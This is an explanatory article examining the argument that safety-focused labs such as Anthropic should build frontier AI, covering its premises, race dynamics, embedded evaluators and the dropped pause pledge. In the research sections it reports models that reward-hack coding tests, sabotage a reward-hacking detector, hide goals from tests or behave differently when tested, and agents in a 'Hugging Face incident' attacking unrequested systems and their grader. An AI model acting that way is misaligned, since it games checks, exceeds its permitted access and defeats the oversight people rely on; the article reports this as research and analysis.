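# The frontier-presence argument for founding or joining safety-focused AI labs

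## The argument and its premises

The frontier-presence argument is the claim that people worried about advanced artificial intelligence can reduce its dangers by building it themselves at the frontier. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a lab has to keep building new models to stay at the frontier. The argument is the usual public justification for safety-focused labs, which are companies that build frontier models and give reducing AI risk as a main reason for existing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known version in March 2023.

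Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why this may be hard by noting that a novice chess player can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. People supervising a system more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position. Capabilities work is research or engineering that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for instance by making language models more efficient. At a frontier lab, alignment and capabilities work are hard to separate because capabilities work produces the models that alignment researchers study. A lab that wants to study the most dangerous systems in-house must first build them, and most of the dispute over the argument is about that requirement.

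### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The idea is older than Anthropic. OpenAI (2015) gave a related reason for its own existence in its founding announcement. Its founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good or enormous damage, and that nobody could predict when it would come within reach. When it did, they thought, the world would need "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all", and they hoped OpenAI would become that institution. They made it a non-profit because they thought a lab with no duty to earn a return could focus on human impact, and they meant to encourage researchers to publish. They wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015); OpenAI's own page now reads "as possible". Their case rested on who would be in the lead when human-level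 AI came within reach, not on a claim that safety research requires large models.

Five years later some of OpenAI's senior people left to start again. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. The notice, which commenters quoted in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, added that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project with less product development and more research. Two accounts of the reasons differ in emphasis, but both could easily be true. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Amodei, whom Contrary Research quotes in a company profile, attributed it to the shared convictions that models would keep improving almost without end as developers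 added computing power, and that scale alone would not give a model its values.

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021 and counts seven co-founders, including Amodei's sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy at OpenAI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that eleven or more employees had left OpenAI for the company by that May. The founders wanted large models from the start. Anthropic (2021) described itself as "an AI safety and research company" and said it would spend the $124 million on computationally intensive research into large-scale systems. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

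### The purpose and the admitted trade-off

*Core views* opens with Anthropic's forecast that broadly human-level AI was more than 10 percent likely within a decade. Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well robustly, and feared that competition could push companies or nations into deploying systems they had no good reason to trust.

The company then said that "a major reason" for its existence was its belief that safety research had to be done on frontier systems, and that this required an institution able both to work with large models and to put safety first. It listed four grounds for needing large models, chiefly that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that renting access to another company's model through an API (a connection that lets outside programs send it requests) would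 not be enough, because interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, and experiments with training both require models developed in-house. Without that footnote, the argument would support a well-funded institute with a good contract for model access as much as a new competitor.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It also could not let caution leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier, because that would slow research it regarded as vital. It called this "a balancing act" and did not say how much acceleration would be too much. It said that it generally did not publish capabilities research at the time. It also said that after training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it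 put safety research ahead of public release and deployed the model only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It promised public commitments on when it would build more capable models, which became its Responsible Scaling Policy later in 2023.

According to Anthropic, how much good such a lab can do depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, the company's actions make little difference. If it is hard but solvable, the company can find safe training methods and spread them. If it is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic saw its role as gathering evidence of this and raising the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous systems. That would require the company to argue against the product it depends on for revenue.

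### The theory as Amodei told it in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, told the founding story more personally. Amodei came to AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine, and soon began to question whether anyone should work in the field at all. Amodei concluded that the danger depends on what safeguards developers build, how carefully they train a model, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With many organizations able to build powerful AI, a company that made these choices well could lower the risk from the whole industry. Others would adopt its published methods and match its practices to compete for staff, a process Amodei calls the race to the top. The public would also learn more about the risks. Amodei's claim is that overall risk would be lower than "if we didn't exist".

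In 2023, *Core views* put access to large models at the center of the argument, whereas Amodei's later account relies much more on influence. This matters for the trade-off because a lab can study frontier models from near the front, but Amodei concedes that influence works better from first place and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record still vindicates the strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The November essay keeps that position but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

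Anthropic put the same reasoning most compactly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document written for its own models that sets out the values it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. Anthropic acknowledges there that it is odd to develop what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history while warning about it, and calls this "a calculated bet on our part". The bet is that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. "Bet" is a fair word, because the people making it think the odds are good but could be wrong.

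### The five premises

Put together, these statements yield an argument with five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded people build it.
2. Important safety research needs frontier models built in-house.
3. A frontier lab can influence rivals and governments.
4. These gains exceed the harm of adding a strong competitor.
5. The lab will keep its priorities under commercial pressure.

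The conclusion is that the safety-focused lab should exist.

Premise 1 concerns whether powerful AI arrives, not when. A lab that cannot prevent powerful AI might still bring it forward by a year or two, and the lost time would count as a harm under premise 4. Premise 1 matters because if safety-minded people could prevent the technology simply by declining to build it, they would have little reason to take on the risks of building it.

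Premises 2 and 3 describe separate benefits, and either premise could be true without the other. A lab might make discoveries about alignment that its rivals ignore, or it might change industry practice and legislation while its research yields little. Premise 2 also combines the claim that safety research needs frontier models with the claim that the researchers' own employer has to build them, and someone can accept the first without the second.

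Premise 4 compares the new lab's benefits with its harms, which are any acceleration it adds to AI development and any pressure it puts on other companies to hurry. Amodei compares the actual world with one in which Anthropic does not exist, which is the natural comparison for asking whether the company has done net good. But the conclusion requires a slightly harder test, because the same founders might have done something else with the same money. Someone who thinks an independent research institute would have been better could accept premise 4 in full and still say that the lab was a mistake.

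Premise 5 is a prediction about decisions the lab has not yet faced. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) includes it in the founding idea that the world would be better off if the people developing AI understood its risks deeply and were "willing to take costly action to avoid them". OpenAI's founders had looked to non-profit status for protection. Anthropic is instead a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares. The law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and an entity that the co-founders control will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders. If premise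 5 fails despite this structure, the harm of an extra competitor remains while the gains gradually disappear.

### Whether a particular person should join

The argument needs a further premise to get from "this lab should exist" to "this person should work there", because none of the five premises is about an individual applicant. The further premise is that this person would do more good on balance in this role than whoever would otherwise fill it, and more than the person could do elsewhere.

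Either conclusion can be true without the other. Even if Anthropic's existence is a good thing, it may have plenty of engineers to make its models faster, and a particular engineer might do more good at a government evaluator. A researcher who thinks founding Anthropic was a mistake might still have good reason to take a job there now that it exists, if they would make its models safer than the next candidate would. In practice, people often decide whether to join a lab by asking only whether it is good that the lab exists. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 largely out of belief in the founding premise, and quit in 2026 partly for lack of confidence that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. Both reasons concern the lab, but the role was also worth considering, since Zarkesh began there in research on training models to operate computers.

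### Three arguments that resemble it

People often confuse the frontier-presence argument with the claim that "we must build safe AI before others build unsafe AI". On that view, speed is itself a safety measure because the good comes from finishing first. The frontier-presence argument requires only being close enough to the frontier to do the research and be heard. Amodei explicitly denies that the race to the top is a sprint between companies to finish a safe system before a rival finishes an unsafe one. He still supports something like that race between countries, however, insisting in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

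The frontier-presence argument also differs from the argument that AI's benefits justify its risks. Amodei rejects that framing because it treats building AI as a gamble with fixed odds. It also justifies more than a safety-focused lab would want, because if the benefits were enough, they would justify a careless developer as readily as a careful one. Someone could accept the frontier-presence argument and still wish that nobody were building these systems. Anthropic went some way toward this position in 2023, when it wrote that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected. Still, the company includes the benefits in its case. In September Amodei counted losing them among the harms of not building. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the founders told prospective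 shareholders they started Anthropic in large part to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

The last of the three is "someone else would take the job". It resembles premise 1 applied to one employee, but at best it shows that taking the job does little harm, because the work would go ahead anyway. If the replacement would do the same work equally well, taking the job also does little good. Someone who joins a lab to make AI safer needs roughly the opposite to be true, namely that the next candidate would have done the job worse or cared less about the part that matters.

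## What a lab gains by building frontier models

### Why research might need the largest models

Premise 2 is that important safety research needs frontier models built in-house. Anthropic defended it in *Core views* by arguing that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. It granted that small models might in principle have been enough, but gave four reasons for thinking they weren't.

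The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. A model can't mislead its overseers in any sustained way until it understands that it has overseers, so weaker models give researchers little deception to study. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers also have to learn how methods change as models grow, because a technique that works at one size may fail at the next. Anthropic expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger.

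Only some of this work requires the newest models. Constitutional AI needed a model that was large in 2022, but researchers can now download better ones for free. Tracking how a method performs across model sizes takes a series of models, most of them behind the frontier. Studying dangers that emerge as models approach human ability, and proving that a system is dangerous, do require frontier models. These two goals are awkward because they imply that someone must build a dangerous system to find out that it is dangerous. Anthropic also argued, more practically, that a lab with its own models can quickly put new safety methods into real systems.

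### What outsiders can find

Anthropic said in its footnote that an API couldn't support some work, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Two studies of the same phenomenon suggest that Anthropic was partly right.

Betley, Tan and colleagues did the research for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) outside the frontier labs. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant provides insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When they then asked the model a set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, some of them in favor of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the bad code alone can't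 explain it. The researchers also found the effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether something similar could arise from a lab's ordinary training. Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the task, for instance by making a test program report success. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and learning to cheat also led it to behave worse in other ways. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehavior, even though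 the model kept cheating.

So outsiders discovered the phenomenon by fine-tuning through an API, which the footnote had ruled out. Insiders then showed that it could arise in realistic training and tested a remedy there, which required a lab's training tasks. But an outside team with those tasks and enough computing power could have run the second study.

Outsiders have a harder time measuring what the newest models can do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data that autumn, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the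 company's own research, reports that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

The same access let METR disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only API access would have struggled to support that claim.

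### Access without building

METR's work suggests a way to study frontier models without founding a company. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. They would check the company's safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did.

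Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case. A misaligned model could do harm inside a company long before release. Much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models, and a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. The reasoning is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself.

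The arrangement is new and rather loose. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The consulting firm Accenture will also supply evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in that announcement that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

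Anthropic also keeps some control over what the public learns. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit them because governments insist. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them, and draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. METR's published disagreement is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, but one dissent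 early in the relationship can't show how evaluators will behave after several years.

Embedded evaluation therefore weakens premise 2 but doesn't refute it. Evaluators can learn a lot about a lab's models, but their job isn't to choose what the lab trains or to use its computing power to develop new methods. They also need a lab willing to let them in, and being the first to do so counts in favor of a safety-focused lab. If every frontier company gave evaluators this access, the research case for adding another company would be much weaker.

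### When the experiments mislead

The value of this research also depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic planned for an optimistic scenario in which alignment is easy, an intermediate one in which it is hard but solvable, and a pessimistic one in which it is essentially unsolvable. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody should build very advanced systems.

A frontier lab's research does the most good in the intermediate scenario, where the lab finds problems and fixes them. Its experiments would help least in the pessimistic scenario, where building models does the most harm. Anthropic itself warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so a lab in the pessimistic scenario would test each model, get reassuring results and take them as permission to build the next.

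Anthropic's answer was to rely on interpretability. If a model passes even very hard tests for hidden goals, alignment may be easy, or the model may have learned to hide its goals from the tests. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible by other methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It also said that developers should assume they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had sufficient evidence otherwise. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, treats this as a commitment and argues that Anthropic hasn't lived up to it.

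Some of the disagreement is about how likely it is that aligning superhuman AI would require a pause of ten years or more. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* recounts a discussion of this probability with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of Anthropic. Both participants thought a 15 percent chance was enough to matter for the company's strategy, but Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5 percent. The post concedes that at 5 percent the right course would be unclear, because the risk from misaligned AI would have to be weighed against the risk of catastrophic misuse. Neither figure comes from a calculation, and even a 5 percent chance of needing such a long pause is worrying.

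Recent events give some evidence against the bleakest version, in which models hide every problem until it is too late. In the Hugging Face incident earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. The failure was visible and the damage was small. But a visible failure in one system doesn't rule out better-hidden failures in another, and Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this one because the problem arose much earlier in development.

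### More time or stronger models

Amodei's September essay changed the research argument. He thought the 2023 calls to pause AI development made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. He compared studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

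The comparison with bacteria is too strong. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, only a year after the first prominent calls for a pause, and it was capable enough for researchers to discover emergent misalignment. But suppose Amodei is right about both periods. Then in 2023 researchers had no models worth studying, which was a reason to build stronger ones. Now they have such models but need more time to study them, and building stronger ones leaves them less.

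Researchers still have something to learn from the next model. It might develop a problem that no current model has, and a method that works today might fail on it. These are reasons to build it eventually, but they are weak reasons to build it this year if current models contain more unexplored problems than researchers can handle. By Amodei's own account, a lab with no competitors would not keep going at the same speed for the sake of its safety research.

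Premise 2 therefore still supports having access to frontier models, but gives much less support to advancing the frontier now. A lab that slowed down alone would still have its existing models to study, but it would fall behind the frontier. The case for keeping up with rivals now depends mainly on premise 3, that a frontier lab can influence them and their governments.

### How the race to the top should work

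*Core views* offered little on this point. In *Anthropic*, a note on the essay, Matuschak asked why other labs would take any notice of the company's safety research and how the company would relate to governments.

Amodei has since described how a lab's practices can spread to its rivals through hiring. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This can influence any rival that wants the same engineers, even one that isn't persuaded the practice is right. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

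This is a plausible account of how firms behave, and Amodei has seen more of it than most. But it is one interested person's recollection, and it names no practice or company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that it can produce a false signal, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for. The mechanism should also work better for practices that recruits can see and admire than for expensive precautions that nobody outside the company notices.

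Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence as well as racing to the top on safety, and draws its rivals into both races. That might be a fair exchange if safety practices at the "top" were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "still woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that the method works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a lab could keep much of its influence from second place and do less to speed up everyone else.

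### Who followed, and why

The best evidence of influence is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones, many modeled on Anthropic's. The frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

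Anthropic published its safety framework first and others borrowed its design, which is about as good as evidence of imitation gets in this area. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured promises from 16 AI companies to publish such frameworks, so some would probably have written one anyway. Anthropic's example may have mattered most by showing officials what they could reasonably ask for. A think tank that drafted the same document couldn't have shown that a company could operate under it.

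Imitation can also weaken safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The new policy does fit a race to the top in one respect, because Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But a company can't withdraw from a law as it can from a voluntary commitment, so the spread of safety commitments into legislation is more valuable than their imitation by other companies.

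The response to Amodei's September essay is weaker evidence, because interest in slowing down predated it. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing down. But OpenAI had delayed a model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. On 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay appeared, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Pachocki as hoping for voluntary slowdowns.

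These people were all reacting to AI beginning to speed up AI research and to the Hugging Face incident, which had alarmed the whole industry. Amodei probably made it easier for rivals to agree in public, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than changing their minds. Agreeing also required little of them. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of consensus and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

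The White House accord of 29 September raises the same problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it covers protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, the failure in the Hugging Face incident. The accord came 17 days after the essay, and Amodei regards it as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation. But a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators falls well short of giving them employee-like access. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Clearer evidence of Anthropic's influence would be a rival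 taking the more demanding step of giving outsiders free access to its training process.

### The dispute over lobbying

Influence is a benefit only if the lab uses it well. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still objects to letting AI companies set the pace or shape their own regulation. Karpf thinks Anthropic favors rules that give it an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. That pattern is hard to interpret, because a company that sincerely wanted to raise standards would also adopt them first and then ask lawmakers to impose them on everyone.

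A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would constrain it, and some of its proposals would. The Decoder describes a plan under which frontier developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing a lenient evaluator. Williams and Freund nevertheless found Anthropic's advocacy too timid by its own logic. If it can't adopt some precautions alone because rivals would overtake it, as it says, it ought to press harder for laws that bind them all.

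Karpf would rather rely on rules that AI companies haven't helped to write. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has pointed out that the agency could enforce regulations much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. Such enforcement wouldn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill, though much of it would come only after the harm was done.

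In November Amodei accepted the part about liability but denied that liability alone could keep AI safe, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. He argued that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from liability for the harm they cause. He had also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state regulation without replacing it with federal rules. These positions make it hard to cast Anthropic simply as an opponent of regulation. Karpf's objection still stands, because it concerns who shapes the rules and applies even to a company with good intentions.

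## The charges of racing and rationalization

Even a lab with a good influence on its rivals could do more harm than good by existing. The charge of racing is that such a lab speeds up the development it warns about, which would make premise 4 false. The charge of rationalization is that its leaders would find reasons to keep building no matter what they learned, which would make premise 5 false.

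### How another competitor speeds things up

A strong new competitor brings money into the field. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors would probably have put some of that money into other AI companies anyway, so the field gained less than the full sum, but nobody knows how much less. Similarly, the engineers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic were already building large models, but an engineer who would have refused a job at an ordinary AI company adds to capabilities work by improving models at a safety-focused lab.

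New products also put pressure on rivals. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while OpenAI and Google continued to release frequent updates. In a 2023 podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic hadn't caused the big acceleration of the previous winter, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. That defense assumes that one company's product can make another hurry. It was fair in 2023, but it is harder to make now that Anthropic helps set the pace.

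In a pitch deck that later leaked, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Some defenders read "anyone" as meaning newcomers and not OpenAI, which is possible but strained. A lab that believes the prediction has a strong reason not to fall behind for even one generation of models.

The newest source of acceleration is AI itself. A lab can use a better model to write code and run experiments, and so build the next model sooner. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index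 that combines many benchmarks into one score, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate is fairly uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, less than a year away.

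METR measured Anthropic's own speed, not its effect on other companies' speed. Those companies also use AI in their research, so the study can't show how fast the field would be moving if Anthropic had never existed. But it does make Amodei's admission that leading "also accelerates the field" more serious. A lab's lead gives it influence over its rivals, but it also gives the lab better AI for extending that lead and gives the rivals more reason to chase it.

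### Whether others would build it anyway

The usual reply is premise 1, that others would build powerful AI anyway. This is very likely true. OpenAI and Google were training large models before Anthropic existed, and both would have continued. But this doesn't show how much later they would have reached today's level without Anthropic.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended a six-week delay as "very substantial" by saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap suggests a rough limit on the damage Anthropic does by racing, because if its models vanished tomorrow, a rival would probably match them within months. This is a good argument about the effect of removing Anthropic now, but a weaker one about the effect of never having founded it, since its rivals may be only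 a few months behind partly because they have spent years competing with it.

Rivals can also choose to slow down. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Amodei's November essay, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. The pause shows that "others would build anyway" is no reason to treat rivals' speed as fixed, though one pause doesn't show that OpenAI would have developed AI slowly in a world without Anthropic. Amodei's own campaign for pacing the frontier also depends on rivals being able to change their speed.

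### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that without the safety-focused lab, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent. With the lab, there is a 30 percent chance that it builds the first very powerful system, at a risk of 12 percent. There is a 70 percent chance that a rival does so, at a risk of 19 percent, because the lab has slightly improved the rival's practices. The average risk is

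(0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 19) = 16.9 percent.

The lab therefore helps only if the time lost to acceleration adds less than 3.1 percentage points of risk.

Now suppose the lab is only a little more careful than its rivals and has no influence on them. The risk is 19 percent if it builds first and 20 percent if a rival does. The average risk is 19.7 percent, and the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, which almost any acceleration would cancel out.

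In the first case, 2.4 of the 3.1 points of benefit come from the chance that the lab builds first, and the other 0.7 from its influence on the rival. That gives the lab's leaders a reason to go faster. If they raised their chance of building first from 30 to 50 percent, the benefit would grow to 4.5 points. But if the extra speed added more than 1.4 points of risk, they would have made things worse overall, even though their lab was more likely to build first.

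If Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two of alignment work could help, losing a year would do comparable harm, and these margins look thin. Suppose a lost year adds 5 points, another invented figure. The lab in the first case could then bring powerful AI forward by about seven months before it did net harm, and the lab in the second by about three weeks. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for Anthropic. Its supporters and critics mostly disagree about how much safer it is than its rivals, and the example suggests a small advantage isn't enough.

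### A test for rationalization

Rationalization here means reasoning, sincere or not, that would justify the same conduct whatever the evidence. The frontier-presence argument is open to this charge because it can justify building frontier models in opposite circumstances. If alignment looks easy, a lab can argue that it can build safely, and if alignment looks hard, that it needs stronger models to study. A lab that has fallen behind can argue that it must catch up to stay relevant, while a lab in the lead can argue that it has more influence and should keep it.

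A sound argument can also survive many kinds of evidence, so that pattern alone proves little. Better tests are whether the lab said in advance what would make it stop, whether it has made choices that put it at a disadvantage, and whether outsiders can hold it to its commitments.

In the November essay, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he doesn't say what evidence would change that belief, and the people who would have to be persuaded run the company.

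### The early assurances

The oldest dispute is about whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had such a policy. The writer Gwern discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that it would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for others to move first. Amodei said in a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organizations.

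The first two Claude models fitted that description. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its rivals' models. Critics said the company had either broken a promise or let people believe in one it had never made. Its defenders replied that Claude 3 was barely ahead of GPT-4, which was then a year old, and that nobody could point to an explicit commitment. One employee recalled that, before joining, they had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about releases, not as a rule against advancing the state of the art.

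The public evidence doesn't settle whether Amodei made a promise. But several people formed the same impression, so a simple misunderstanding by one listener is unlikely. Anthropic gained from that impression if it led safety-minded investors and recruits to trust the company more. The pitch deck and the assurances don't strictly contradict each other, since a company could in principle keep its best models private and still be too far ahead to catch. But the deck makes matters worse, because investors and safety advocates could easily have come away with very different ideas of what Anthropic was trying to do.

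The most important fact for the charge of rationalization is that nobody wrote the assurance down. An unwritten understanding can't serve as a stopping condition, because the company can change its strategy without having to announce the change.

### The pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such pledge.

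Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred a more flexible approach over binding itself in advance. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

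The concern about incentives is sound and applies to anyone who writes such a policy. The concern about competitors is a weaker reason for changing course, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge, and a commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing means falling behind. The political outlook was part of what had changed by 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said that sufficient regulation didn't look likely and that the highest level of security against theft wasn't currently achievable. Those are real findings, so the change wasn't purely for convenience.

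The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The first version had an exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless rival. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had never expected the company to pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They still thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

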